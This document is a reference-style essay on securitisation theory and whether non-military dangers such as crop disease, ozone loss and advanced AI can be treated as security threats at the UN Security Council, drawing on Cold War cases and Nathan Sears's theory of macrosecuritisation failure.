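# Whether non-military issues, including advanced AI, can be securitised when the great powers are divided

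## What securitisation means and how the Security Council decides

Securitisation is the process by which political actors present an issue as a threat to survival, and others accept it as one, so that measures outside normal politics seem justified. Ole Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) brought the term into general use in the study of international relations. Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory most fully in *Security* (1998). Scholars call the approach the Copenhagen School because Buzan and Wæver worked at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute.

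Much of the research looks inside states, where a government speaks to its own public. McDonald (2008) noted in *Securitization and the Construction of Security* that immigration is the most common case. There is no government above states to take emergency measures. The nearest substitute is the United Nations Security Council, which has fifteen member states and whose decisions bind all UN members. Its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can each veto a resolution. Governments have brought several non-military issues before the Council, meaning issues whose danger does not come from armed force: infectious disease, climate change and, since 2023, advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose systems and their expected successors). Whether securitisation can succeed there when the great powers disagree depends partly on what counts as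 success and partly on what a Council vote can do.

### The steps of a securitising move

Suppose a new fungus attacks wheat in a country that lives largely on bread. At first only plant pathologists care, and in the Copenhagen School's terms the fungus is non-political. It becomes political once newspapers report on it and the agriculture ministry asks parliament for money to spray. Ministers answer questions, the opposition disputes the budget, and farmers sue for compensation. However many fields die, the fungus has not yet been securitised. The size of a danger does not settle how governments treat it. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a step-by-step account of the theory, illustrates this with road deaths, which outnumber deaths from terrorism every year but have never produced a comparable emergency.

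The prime minister says on television that if the fungus is still in the soil at spring planting, there will be no harvest and the nation will starve. This is a securitising move, and she is the securitising actor. The referent object, the thing whose survival she says is at stake, is the nation, though she could have chosen another, such as the rural way of life. Her claim describes a threat to existence and gives a date after which it will be too late.

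She then proposes a way out. Soldiers would burn infected farms without the owners' consent, the courts would hear no claims until autumn, and the government would halt grain exports that a treaty obliges it to allow. These are extraordinary measures because normal rules forbid them and only the threat is supposed to excuse them. Parliament is the audience, the body whose acceptance she needs. The fungus becomes a securitised issue only if Parliament grants the powers. Otherwise, she has only made a securitising move.

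Some circumstances make acceptance more likely. The Copenhagen School calls them facilitating conditions, and McDonald lists three: the form of the claim, the position of the speaker, and the history people associate with the threat. The prime minister's deadline gives her claim the right form, and her office gives her a standing that a botanist lacks. If people in the country remember a famine, she has to explain very little about the threat.

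Securitisation theory draws on the idea of a speech act, which the philosopher J. L. Austin developed for utterances that do something instead of describing something, such as "I do" at a wedding. Wæver argued that "security" works the same way. By uttering it, a state's representative moves an issue into a special area and claims a right to use whatever means will block the danger. The theory explains how people come to treat an issue as an emergency, but it can't be used to test whether the alarm is justified, since an attempt to securitise an issue can succeed when the danger is trivial or fail when it is grave.

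### Why the theory left the military sector, and why its authors preferred to turn back

For most of the twentieth century, "security" in international politics meant defending the state, chiefly against armies. During the 1980s, many scholars wanted to extend the term to poverty, human rights and the environment. Wæver was willing to add to the list of things that could threaten a state, but he objected to adding ever more things in need of protection, from the individual to the whole world, because the word would then cover everything politically desirable.

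He reasoned that military threats had been special because a conquered state can no longer decide anything for itself, so the question of invasion comes before all others. Buzan had added that armies arrive quickly. But if economic or political methods could overturn a political order in the same way, they would pose the same kind of problem, and the state would again treat the matter as urgent and claim the right to use exceptional means. Logically, it was a coincidence that military force had usually been the last resort.

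The 1998 book divided the wider field into five sectors: military, political, economic, societal and environmental. It also let the referent object vary between them. According to Critical Legal Thinking, the referent object in the societal sector is typically a national or religious identity, while in the environmental sector it can be anything from a single species to the planet's climate. Wæver had taken a narrower view in 1995, insisting that the concept of security refers to the state and calling "global security" an unclear term. Any claim about a danger to everyone relies on the broader view, and Buzan and Wæver later coined "macrosecuritisation" for cases whose referent object is larger than a state.

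Wæver and his colleagues showed that almost anything could become a security issue, but they mostly advised against making it one. They preferred desecuritisation, which means moving an issue out of emergency treatment and back into normal politics. Wæver's slogan for this was "less security, more politics!" He drew the lesson from Cold War Europe, where communist governments regarded almost any social contact with the West as potentially dangerous. Calling such contact a security matter freed them from limits on how they could respond. In his account, Western détente policy worked by removing some of the threats, and with them some of the governments' excuses for escaping those limits.

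He was equally wary of the then fashionable phrase "environmental security", and collected several arguments against it. Security is traditionally a contest of wills, whereas nobody pollutes in order to conquer. The label invites a centralised state response, which Richard Moss thought badly suited to global environmental problems. It encourages people to blame other countries and overlook their own contribution. It also helps defend the status quo, whether or not the status quo is worth defending. The wheat fungus shows how this kind of harm can arise, because once soldiers burn farms without compensation, farmers have a strong reason to hide an infection.

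Not everyone accepts the preference. Some critics argue that climate change is so dire that governments ought to securitise it, if only to mobilise resources. McDonald instead objects that "security" need not mean emergency powers. For example, Amnesty International used the word to demand human rights when it campaigned in the 1990s over abuses against Kurds in Turkey. McDonald also notes that even in 1995 Wæver did not rule out that securitising a particular issue might be useful.

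In *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011), Lene Hansen found that researchers had applied the term "desecuritisation" to four different processes. An issue may lose its emergency status while the larger conflict behind it remains, or another threat may take its place. The parties may resolve the danger and return the matter to public debate. Or the issue may drop out of politics altogether, leaving the people at risk unheard. Any of these processes can remove an issue from a council's agenda, so its absence is poor evidence that anyone has dealt with it.

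### When has a securitising move succeeded?

One could say that the prime minister in the earlier example succeeded when she spoke, when parliament voted, or when the first farm burned. McDonald shows that the Copenhagen School's own texts support each of these readings. His example is Tony Blair's case for invading Iraq. Blair may have securitised Saddam Hussein's weapons programme through his public statements, through the parliamentary vote, or only with the invasion.

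The ambiguity appears throughout the 1998 book. Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or ordinary emergency measures*, compares two of its passages. In the first, an issue counts as securitised only if the audience accepts it as a threat, but the adoption of an emergency measure is not required. The next page defines securitisation by three components, including emergency action and the breaking of rules. Floyd reconciles the passages by treating an issue as securitised once the audience accepts the claim, but calling the securitisation "successful" only once extraordinary measures follow. This reading is charitable and perhaps makes the book seem more consistent than it is.

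A deeper difficulty is whether calling something a threat securitises it directly or only by persuading an audience. In Austin's example, a bride and groom marry by saying the words in the right setting, without having to persuade the guests. Philosophers call this an illocutionary act. Persuasion is perlocutionary, an effect on listeners that may not occur. Thierry Balzacq argued that the audience remained vague in the theory because Austin's model gave it no role. Vuori sides with Wæver and defends an illocutionary reading that still allows for context. McDonald thinks the Copenhagen School will almost certainly have to play down either the power of the utterance or the idea that people negotiate security between them. The choice seems easier when one state addresses others, because no state can put another under an obligation merely by calling something a threat.

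Floyd's solution drops the requirement of acceptance. On her account, securitisation succeeds when an actor identifies a threat that justifies a response, the actor or someone under the actor's instructions then changes behaviour, and the actor justifies the change by pointing to the threat. She has good empirical grounds for not requiring extraordinary measures, because researchers on migration, HIV/AIDS and climate change kept finding security policies that broke no rules. The third condition also guards against the common error of crediting a speech with a policy that the government would have adopted anyway.

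A drawback of Floyd's test is that a rather thin response can count as success. She accepts a subtle change in an existing policy, provided that the actor regards it as security policy. She also separates success from averting the danger, since a government may securitise an issue for money or status, act on it, and leave the referent object no safer. Asking whether it acted may be enough for a single government, but an international body can accept a claim in full and then do almost nothing, so acceptance, action and effect need to be recorded separately.

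### Who the audience is when the listeners are states

Scholars agree that the audience matters but have had trouble saying who it is. Wertman and Kaunert (2023) still placed it first among the parts of the theory that need development. Côté (2015), in *Social Securitization Theory*, reviewed 32 empirical studies and concluded that audiences argue back and help to shape both the threat and the policy, rather than simply accepting or rejecting them. In a later article, he defined the audience as those who can authorise the actor's view of the issue and legitimise treating it as a security matter.

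That definition picks out parliament in the wheat country and, in the Security Council, the states whose votes a proposal needs. Which states those are, and how many, depends on the proposal. The definition also explains why public support counts for little, since a hundred governments may endorse a claim in an open debate without any of them being able to authorise anything.

Floyd would describe the same scene differently. For her, only someone who can act on a threat, or order others to act, makes a securitising move. Anyone else makes a "securitising request". A small state that urges the Council to treat crop disease as a threat is therefore making a request, and the Council is the potential securitising actor. In *Securitisation and the function of functional actors* (2020), she also limited the audience to those the speech addresses: the source of the threat, which is warned, and the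 referent object, which is promised protection. She uses the term "functional actors" for others who support or oppose the move on someone else's behalf. She adds that their power to oppose it is not the formal veto of the permanent members.

Côté's definition fits the Council better, because the power to refuse there is set out in law and its use is recorded. But Floyd's version draws attention to overlapping roles that Côté's can hide. If the fungus travels in seed that a permanent member exports, that government is the source of the threat, its own citizens eat bread too, and its vote alone can block a response. The source of a threat seldom holds a veto in a national parliament, but this may be normal among states when the most powerful economies produce the danger.

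McDonald also complains that the theory attends to powerful speakers and neglects everyone else. This criticism has some force here, because only governments vote in the Council and the farmers can reach it only through a diplomat. He also doubts that issues become threats at a single moment, because officials can build up a sense of danger through years of routine work. A Council vote can therefore easily seem more decisive than it was, because it has a clear date.

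### How the Council decides

The Council has five permanent members and ten elected ones. The General Assembly, in which every UN member has a seat, elects the ten for two-year terms. Article 27 of the UN Charter gives each of the fifteen members one vote and divides decisions into two kinds.

Procedural decisions, such as adding an item to the agenda, need the votes of any nine members and cannot be vetoed. All other decisions, including substantive resolutions, need nine votes and no negative vote from a permanent member. The Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, but the Council has long adopted resolutions when permanent members abstain, and the International Court of Justice endorsed that practice in 1971. A permanent member can therefore abstain to let a text pass without supporting it.

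The Council can also issue statements without voting. Its president reads out a presidential statement on behalf of all fifteen members. The statement requires consensus, so any member, including an elected one, can block it. Members can also hold Arria-formula meetings, which are less formal and are named after Diego Arria, the Venezuelan ambassador who began the practice in 1992. One member invites the others to hear experts or witnesses. These are not Council meetings, so they need no agreement on the agenda and no decisions can be taken at them. Governments use them, among other things, to discuss subjects that other members would keep out of formal Council meetings.

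Suppose the wheat country has persuaded a friendly member to raise the fungus at the Security Council. Ten members are in favour, three of them permanent. Four are against, two of them permanent. One elected member abstains.

| Proposal | What it needs | Outcome with these positions |
|---|---|---|
| Put crop disease on the agenda | Nine votes | Passes, ten to four |
| Presidential statement | No objection from any of the fifteen | Fails |
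| Resolution naming crop disease as a threat | Nine votes and no permanent member against | Fails, although ten members support it |

If the two permanent opponents abstained instead, the resolution would pass with ten votes for, two against and three abstentions, even though no member had changed its view of the fungus. A resolution with eight votes in favour and seven abstentions, on the other hand, fails without any veto. To know whether a draft failed because of great-power opposition or a lack of support, one has to check the tally and who voted against.

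Under Article 39, the Council determines whether a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. The Charter does not define "threat to the peace" or limit it to military threats. In January 1992 the Council's president, speaking for a meeting of heads of state and government, said that non-military sources of instability in the economic, social, humanitarian and ecological fields had become threats to peace and security. The Council therefore has the power to determine that a crop disease threatens the peace, and the obstacle to doing so would be political.

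A threat determination does not by itself oblige anyone to act. It allows the Council to use the measures in Chapter VII of the Charter, which include sanctions and other steps short of force under Article 41 and force under Article 42. Article 25 commits every UN member to carry out the Council's decisions, so a resolution in which the Council "decides" that states shall inspect grain shipments binds even states that had no vote on it, whereas one in which it only "encourages" inspections is not binding. This power over states outside the Council is the nearest thing in international politics to the prime minister's emergency powers, and it helps to explain why governments argue so hard over whether a subject belongs in the Council. A delegate who says that crop disease is a matter for agricultural agencies is arguing against securitisation, whatever the motive.

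### Five levels of collective response

"Success" can mean many things, so this reference uses the following scale to record how far a claim has got. The scale is the reference's own and does not come from the Copenhagen School or the UN.

1. **Formal debate.** The Council, or another intergovernmental body, takes up the issue at an official meeting. An Arria-formula meeting falls short of this.
2. **Collective statement.** States agree on words about the issue, as in a presidential statement, a General Assembly resolution or a summit declaration.
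3. **Resolution naming a threat.** The Council adopts a resolution that calls the issue a threat to international peace and security, in the strongest case through a threat determination under Article 39. Wording that speaks only of a possible risk lies between levels 2 and 3.
4. **Collective measures.** States act together on the issue, through binding duties, inspections, missions, shared funds or agreed limits.
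5. **A response large enough to reduce the danger.** The measures are of a size and kind that could make the referent object noticeably safer.

In the Copenhagen School's terms, levels 2 and 3 record degrees of acceptance and level 4 records action. Level 5 is the effect, which Floyd distinguishes from success. The levels are ordered by how much states commit themselves to, not by how hard each step is. A single elected member can block a presidential statement but not a resolution, so the Council can sometimes reach level 3 when it cannot reach level 2. States can also skip a level. If they funded a joint programme against the fungus without ever calling it a threat to peace, they would reach level 4 without level 3, and arguably without securitisation. On the invented tally, the fungus reaches level 1 and stays there within the Council until the objectors relent or abstain.

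## Threats to all of humanity: the Cold War cases and the theory drawn from them

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over several dangers that scientists had described as threats to everyone. They failed to agree on international control of atomic energy in 1946, agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972 and joined a treaty to protect the ozone layer in 1987. Only the ozone case is non-military. The two weapons cases are still relevant because the leading theory of why claims about threats to all of humanity fail was developed from them, and because the dispute over atomic energy reached the Security Council, where it ended in a veto.

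### Atomic energy, 1942 to 1946

Some of the earliest calls for international control of the atomic bomb came from people who were helping to build it. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Moscow about the weapon before using it. Both refused. That September Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, made a similar case to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they expected the American and British lead to last no more than three or four years. They argued that after that, only agreements against secret research and surprise attack could protect anyone from the bigger bombs of an arms race. This was a humanity framing, which presents a danger as a threat to all people and calls for common restraint. It also appealed to national interest, since a lead that would soon expire was worth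 trading for such agreements.

Governments took up the idea after Hiroshima. When the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers met in Moscow in December 1945, the Soviets put atomic energy last on a long agenda, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The UN General Assembly nevertheless created an Atomic Energy Commission in its first resolution, on 24 January 1946. It asked the commission for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons and to protect complying states through inspection and other means.

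Washington needed a plan to present there. The State Department's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) came from consultants under David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, working for a committee that Dean Acheson chaired. Robert Oppenheimer supplied much of the thinking. The consultants reasoned that inspectors who only watched national industries would always be guessing at intentions, because a country can use the same materials and many of the same plants for atomic power and atomic bombs. They therefore wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Any such plant run by a country would then be a violation, whatever its purpose. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, they also wanted the authority to be at the forefront of atomic research, because a body that only enforced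 rules would know too little to recognise a new threat.

Bernard Baruch, a financier and presidential adviser, presented the American proposal on 14 June 1946. His speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), addresses the delegates as fellow citizens of the world and offers them a choice "between the quick and the dead". Few diplomatic speeches frame a threat so purely as one to all of humanity. Baruch also hardened the consultants' plan. He wanted swift punishment for violators, with no veto to protect them, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working.

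Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. The American ambassador in Moscow, Walter Bedell Smith, cabled Washington that Gromyko wanted a ban on making and using atomic weapons and the destruction of existing stocks, which only the United States had. On 1 July the United States exploded another bomb, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and on 24 July Gromyko rejected the Baruch Plan outright. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) is sympathetic to Moscow, but it is right to stress that the new authority would have decided by majority vote and that the United States commanded the majority. Kihss (1946) reported in the New York Herald Tribune article *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* that the commission approved the plan on 30 December, with only the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

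The commission could only recommend, and its reports went to the Security Council. On 22 June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed an American draft that would have approved them. The Council then voted nine to none, with two abstentions, to adopt Resolution 52, which only passed the reports to the General Assembly. On the five-level scale, atomic energy got no further than level 2, a collective statement. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

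The dispute over the veto, the most visible obstacle in 1946, was probably not the decisive one. Stalin had set up a committee to build a Soviet bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. The Carnegie Endowment (2005), an American research institute, argues that he would accept no plan that limited Soviet sovereignty and might lock in the American advantage, even briefly. It also argues that Moscow demanded that the United States disarm first, knowing Washington would refuse. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* fit this reading. They show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe agreement was possible or even desirable.

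American opinion was more divided. *The United States presents the Baruch Plan* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2009) describes how Stimson and the Commerce Secretary, Henry Wallace, favoured sharing atomic information with Moscow, while others, such as the diplomat George Kennan, opposed it. The opponents used what this report calls a national framing, presenting the danger as a threat from a rival state that should be met with strength. *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability* (Deudney, 2024) offers a reason why they won. Many people said the bomb had made the world a single community of danger, but this idea never dominated among those close to governments and armed forces. In the terms of the previous section, the scientists had persuaded a large public that had no power to authorise action.

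### Biological weapons, 1968 to 1972, and the secret Soviet programme

Biologists led the campaign against germ weapons. Matthew Meselson of Harvard lobbied his former colleague Henry Kissinger, by then President Nixon's national security adviser, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg warned that advances in molecular biology could produce agents that nobody could contain. On 25 November 1969 Nixon unilaterally renounced biological weapons. He said they might cause global epidemics and harm future generations.

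Nixon also had national reasons for the decision. The United States already deterred attack with nuclear weapons, and its planners doubted that germ weapons would be much use on a battlefield. Germ weapons were also cheap, so if they had come to be seen as normal, poorer states would have had a way to threaten American cities. Nixon could therefore renounce them for humanity's sake with little loss of American power, whereas Truman in 1946 would have been giving up the most powerful weapon in the world.

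In 1968 Britain proposed that governments deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The Soviet Union objected and presented itself as the champion of a ban on both, which would also have embarrassed the United States over its use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam. It dropped the objection in March 1971. That August the two powers submitted identical draft treaties, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and in the preamble they say they do so "for the sake of all mankind".

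The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating may complain to the Security Council, but a permanent member can veto an investigation of itself. In 1946 Baruch had refused any arrangement that let a violator use the veto to protect itself, and no treaty was agreed. The negotiators of 1971 accepted such an arrangement and reached agreement, though nobody could enforce the treaty against the strongest states.

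The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme, much of it under the cover of a civilian organisation, Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, acknowledged the programme only in 1992. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, calls it the largest biological weapons programme ever, and the only one whose capacity came close to that of nuclear weapons. Some who worked in the programme later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. The convention belongs at level 4 because it is a binding collective measure. It did not reach level 5 during the Cold War because the danger from the largest arsenal grew after the treaty came into force.

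### The ozone layer, 1974 to 1992

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Several countries, including the United States, soon restricted their use in spray cans. In March 1985 governments adopted a framework convention in Vienna that set no limits on production. Two months later British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 committed its members to halving their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons by 1999, and amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned the cut into a full phase-out.

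Neither the American nor the Soviet government presented the matter chiefly as a contest with the other. Officials in Washington argued mainly about skin cancer and money. Government economists found that the benefit of avoiding deaths would far outweigh the cost of substitutes, while newspapers reported that Interior Secretary Donald Hodel preferred to recommend hats and sunglasses. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, came to support international limits in 1986. Soviet negotiators were less enthusiastic and wanted room for factories already in their five-year plan, which a clause in the protocol allowed.

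Members have largely kept the agreement. Russia missed the 1996 deadline for ending production and stopped only in 2000, with foreign funding. Emissions of one of the gases rose again after 2012, and researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, but emissions fell again within a few years. Every UN member state has joined. In January 2023 a UN-backed scientific panel projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. The ozone case therefore reached level 5, which neither of the weapons cases did.

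It is less clear that anyone had securitised ozone loss. Some scientists and campaigners spoke of a threat to life on earth, but the negotiators worked through an environment programme, with cost estimates and grace periods, and no government needed the Security Council to call ozone loss a threat to peace. Wæver prefers normal politics to emergency politics, and by that standard ozone is a good example of dealing with a problem without treating it as a security issue.

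Yet one provision was unusual enough to count as an extraordinary measure. If consensus fails, two-thirds of the members can tighten existing limits and bind the rest without new ratifications, provided they account for enough of the world's consumption. The Soviet Union accepted this in 1987. In 1946 it had denounced majority decisions on atomic energy as a surrender to the United States, but a majority vote over refrigerants put much less at risk.

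### Macrosecuritisation and the missing audience

When Wæver and his colleagues first set out securitisation theory, they expected securitisation to occur mostly between groups of middling size, usually states. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, recall two reasons. States and nations can easily construct each other as threats, and it is hard to find an audience for a claim about a referent object as small as an individual or as large as the whole international system.

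No parliament can grant emergency powers on behalf of all humanity. The only audiences that can authorise such powers are governments, and each answers to a smaller group with its own fears. Humanity also lacks an outside human enemy, the kind of threat that most often persuades an audience to accept sacrifices.

Buzan and Wæver concluded that more securitisation took place at levels between the individual state and the whole international system than they had assumed. They called a securitisation at this intermediate level a macrosecuritisation and treated the Cold War as the outstanding example. Each side claimed to defend a way of life that extended far beyond one country, and people understood local conflicts from Korea to Angola as parts of the larger struggle. A macrosecuritisation can thus unite many states while dividing the world. In 1946 the claim that the bomb threatened humanity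 competed with two others of this kind, one about communism and one about capitalism, each backed by a great power.

China was largely missing from these Cold War bargains, so agreement between Washington and Moscow did not mean agreement among all the great powers. The People's Republic had no seat at the United Nations until 1971, and joined the Biological Weapons Convention only in 1984 and the Montreal Protocol in 1991. *Chinese Macrosecuritization* studies how the country has aligned itself with such global claims, in cases including the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons and climate change.

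### Sears's theory of failure

The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears made the most systematic attempt to explain these outcomes. He defended his dissertation at the University of Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles 2023) and died in a fire the following March, before he could turn it into a book. The dissertation covers three cases: atomic energy, the Biological Weapons Convention and artificial intelligence from 2014, which was still open when he wrote. A conference paper he presented the day before his death covers ten, adding nuclear proliferation, the ozone hole, nuclear winter, global warming, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, the climate emergency and biodiversity loss.

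Sears defined macrosecuritisation failure as a process in which someone with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue presents it as an existential threat to humanity and offers hope of survival through extraordinary action, but states do not respond strongly enough to reduce or neutralise the danger. This standard is stricter than the Copenhagen School's or Floyd's. Anything short of level 5 on the five-level scale is a failure.

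His explanation begins with the lack of a world government. Because no political body has the authority and means to speak for humanity's security and provide it, the great powers decide collectively what happens. They are the audience that matters, and they can also be the securitising actors. In a separate 2021 paper, he defined a great power as a state able to threaten humanity's existence and identified three: the United States, Russia and China. On that definition, the states that must consent to a remedy are also the main sources of the danger.

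Two framings compete inside those states. In the humanity framing, all of humankind is at risk, which leads towards mutual restraint, inspection and limits on sovereignty. In the national framing, the country is at risk, which leads towards deterrence and efforts to stay ahead of the rival. The two conflict because a government can't pool its laboratories with an enemy while racing it. The great powers have room to agree if the humanity framing prevails, but if the national framing does, they fear each other more than the shared danger.

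According to the theory, three variables determine which framing wins. The first is the stability of the international distribution of power. When it is shifting, a government that accepts limits may end up weaker than its rival. The second is the power and interests of domestic securitising actors, such as the scientists, officers and officials who try to persuade decision-makers. The third is what political leaders believe about the threats. The last two variables allow for different outcomes at the same level of rivalry, which is an advantage over a theory based only on the balance of power.

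### Does consensus explain anything?

Rivals did agree in 1972 and again on ozone in 1987, so rivalry alone does not ensure failure. Sears could accept this, because he attributes the outcome to consensus, which rivals sometimes reach. But his theory may then explain very little. If success means that the great powers respond adequately, then explaining it by their agreement on an adequate response only restates the outcome.

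The five-level scale solves part of this problem by separating agreement about a threat from action against it, since governments may agree and still not act. But consensus, as Sears defines it, also requires the great powers to agree that the threat requires extraordinary measures and takes precedence over their other concerns. Once they agree on that much, there is little left for the theory to predict.

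The theory therefore avoids circular reasoning only if a researcher could measure its three variables before knowing how the case ended. The table applies these variables to the two weapons cases and to ozone, which was not one of the dissertation's case studies.

| | Atomic energy, 1946 | Biological weapons, 1972 | Ozone, 1987 to 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of power | Unstable: one state had the bomb and its rival was building one | Fairly stable: rough nuclear parity | Increasingly unstable: the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 |
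| Domestic actors | Advocates of control lost the argument in Washington and had little voice in Moscow | Opponents of germ weapons won in Washington; weapons scientists won in Moscow | Scientists and then industry supported limits in Washington; planners protected factories in Moscow |
| Leaders' beliefs | Truman was uncertain; Stalin distrusted the offer | Nixon saw little use for germ weapons; Soviet leaders approved a secret programme | Reagan accepted limits; Soviet leaders saw little reason to resist |
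| Result | No agreement | Agreement that one side broke | Agreement that members largely kept and tightened |

The distribution of power can be assessed independently of the outcome. In June 1946, anyone could have counted the world's bombs without knowing how the talks would end. But the ozone case contradicts the theory. The biggest shift in power since 1945 occurred between the Montreal Protocol and the second round of amendments, and governments strengthened the treaty throughout. Instability may plausibly matter only where the thing to be limited is itself a source of power, but adding that condition would amend the theory.

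The power of domestic actors is harder to measure fairly, because researchers may infer who was powerful from who won. A careful researcher could use budgets, offices and access to the leader, all of which exist before the decision. Of the three variables, this one best explains the Soviet biological case. By most accounts, scientists with an interest in advanced biology persuaded the leadership to invest in it for military purposes while diplomats were negotiating the ban. It is hard to explain why the Soviet Union signed the ban and cheated on it in the same few years if its government is treated as a single actor.

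The theory is most at risk of circular reasoning when it explains decisions by leaders' beliefs. If the only evidence that Nixon feared epidemics is that he gave up germ weapons, his fear cannot explain his decision. Private records from before the decision can provide independent evidence, and for Stalin the Soviet archives partly do. Such records are usually closed for leaders still in office, so the theory is weakest at forecasting their decisions, which are the ones people most want to forecast.

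The 1946 case also cannot show which of the three variables mattered, because all three pointed towards failure. Whether the biological case counts as a success is disputed, and Belfield says he would have liked to press Sears on this, given the Soviet cheating. Sears included the convention among the cases in which the great powers agreed that a danger demanded extraordinary action. But he defines failure by whether the response is sufficient, and a ban that the largest violator ignored for two decades is hardly sufficient. The convention supports the theory only if success is measured by signatures rather than by safety.

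A simpler account than Sears's could also explain all three cases, which is that governments agreed when they had little to give up. The bomb looked decisive in 1946 and nobody had a substitute for it. Germ weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. Chlorofluorocarbons had replacements within reach, and a handful of companies made most of them. On this account the framings are mostly a result of interests, since officials speak of threats to humanity when the national interest permits it. Sears could answer that interests are not given in advance. Someone has to persuade a government that a weapon is useless or that a lead won't last, as Bush and Conant tried to do and Meselson did. The two accounts are hard to separate with these cases, because the framings changed together with what governments had to give up.

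Belfield also suggests the control of anti-ballistic missiles as an excellent example of great-power cooperation, and this case complicates the sharp contrast between framings. In the treaty of May 1972, the two powers limited their defences against each other's missiles for their own safety, because a country that believed itself shielded might be tempted to strike first. A national framing led to mutual restraint here because each government had concluded that its survival depended on limiting the other's defences. Deudney lists other partial measures of the period, including bans on nuclear weapons in orbit, in Antarctica and on the seabed, none of which required governments to put humanity before the nation.

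### Ideas of time, and technology that stays

Some scholars think great-power rivalry is the wrong explanation for why attempts to securitise global threats fail. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) starts from the observation that calling something an existential threat implies that whatever it threatens could end. Calling something a threat to humanity's survival therefore means treating humanity's time as finite. Modern politics, however, assumes that the future has no limit. Sovereign states make laws, issue debt and plan for successors on that basis, and the paper regards this assumption as one of the things that make a system of sovereign states conceivable.

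A person who takes the end of humanity seriously is therefore driven to demand a different political order, as many advocates of world government did after Hiroshima. Officials who work inside the existing order have a strong incentive to resist that conclusion. Uchaev and Kvartalnov argue that they do so by "eternalizing" the danger, interpreting it as something humanity can live with indefinitely. Their cases are the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992. In an earlier article, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2023) described the resulting dilemma. Belief in a finite future pushes the world towards hierarchy, but belief in an endless one hides how serious the nuclear danger is and makes war more likely.

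When rivalry fades, Sears would expect the chances of agreement to rise, while Uchaev and Kvartalnov would expect officials to go on domesticating the threat, since friendly states are as attached to sovereignty as hostile ones. Washington and Moscow both signed the 1992 climate convention just after the Cold War, but it contained no binding cuts, which favours Uchaev and Kvartalnov's prediction. The ozone treaty does not refute it, because the treaty's supporters never asked anyone to rethink the state. But their argument applies to all sovereign states at all times, so it does not easily explain why the same governments wrote a strict treaty for one gas and a loose one for another, a difference that the cost of compliance explains more directly.

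*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, a January 2026 article in the European Journal of International Relations, builds on Sears and puts more weight on timing. It examines how a dangerous technology gets adopted and then becomes permanent, using the atomic bomb as its case. According to the author's summary, posted as *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, alliances and armed forces had formed around the weapon, and removing it had become difficult. This is an instance of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control when its effects are least known.

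The author also explains why the arrangement lasts. Nuclear deterrence may make large wars rarer but the eventual one far worse. Each generation enjoys most of the benefit and passes much of the risk to the next, so relying on deterrence can look sensible every year and still end in disaster. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, gives a psychological explanation, arguing that nuclear powers keep their weapons partly because established routines give them a stable sense of identity. Both ideas fit the decades after 1949 better than 1946, when only one country had nuclear weapons and few routines had formed around them.

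### Who speaks for humanity

Sears regarded humanity's survival as a proper goal of security policy, and in 2020 he proposed that governments adopt "existential security" as a framework alongside national security. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, question that goal and point out that the proposal is itself a securitising move. It constructs a single humanity in need of protection, and somebody then has to decide what humanity is and what protecting it requires. In the past, people have defined humanity in ways that excluded others. Treating everyone as one endangered population also hides the fact that some countries produce most of the risk and others bear most of it.

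Hobson and Corry's second objection concerns the difference between a threat and a risk. A threat is direct and looming and ends when someone defeats it, whereas a risk is a condition that might one day lead to harm. There are always more risks, so if governments apply emergency logic to them, the emergency need never end. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which they read as leading towards surveillance of the entire planet. They also note that Wæver modelled securitisation on the national security state of the mid-twentieth century, and they suspect that applying the model to the whole planet would carry over that state's habits. They fear that existential security would become the business of "a global security elite" working within the existing hierarchy of states.

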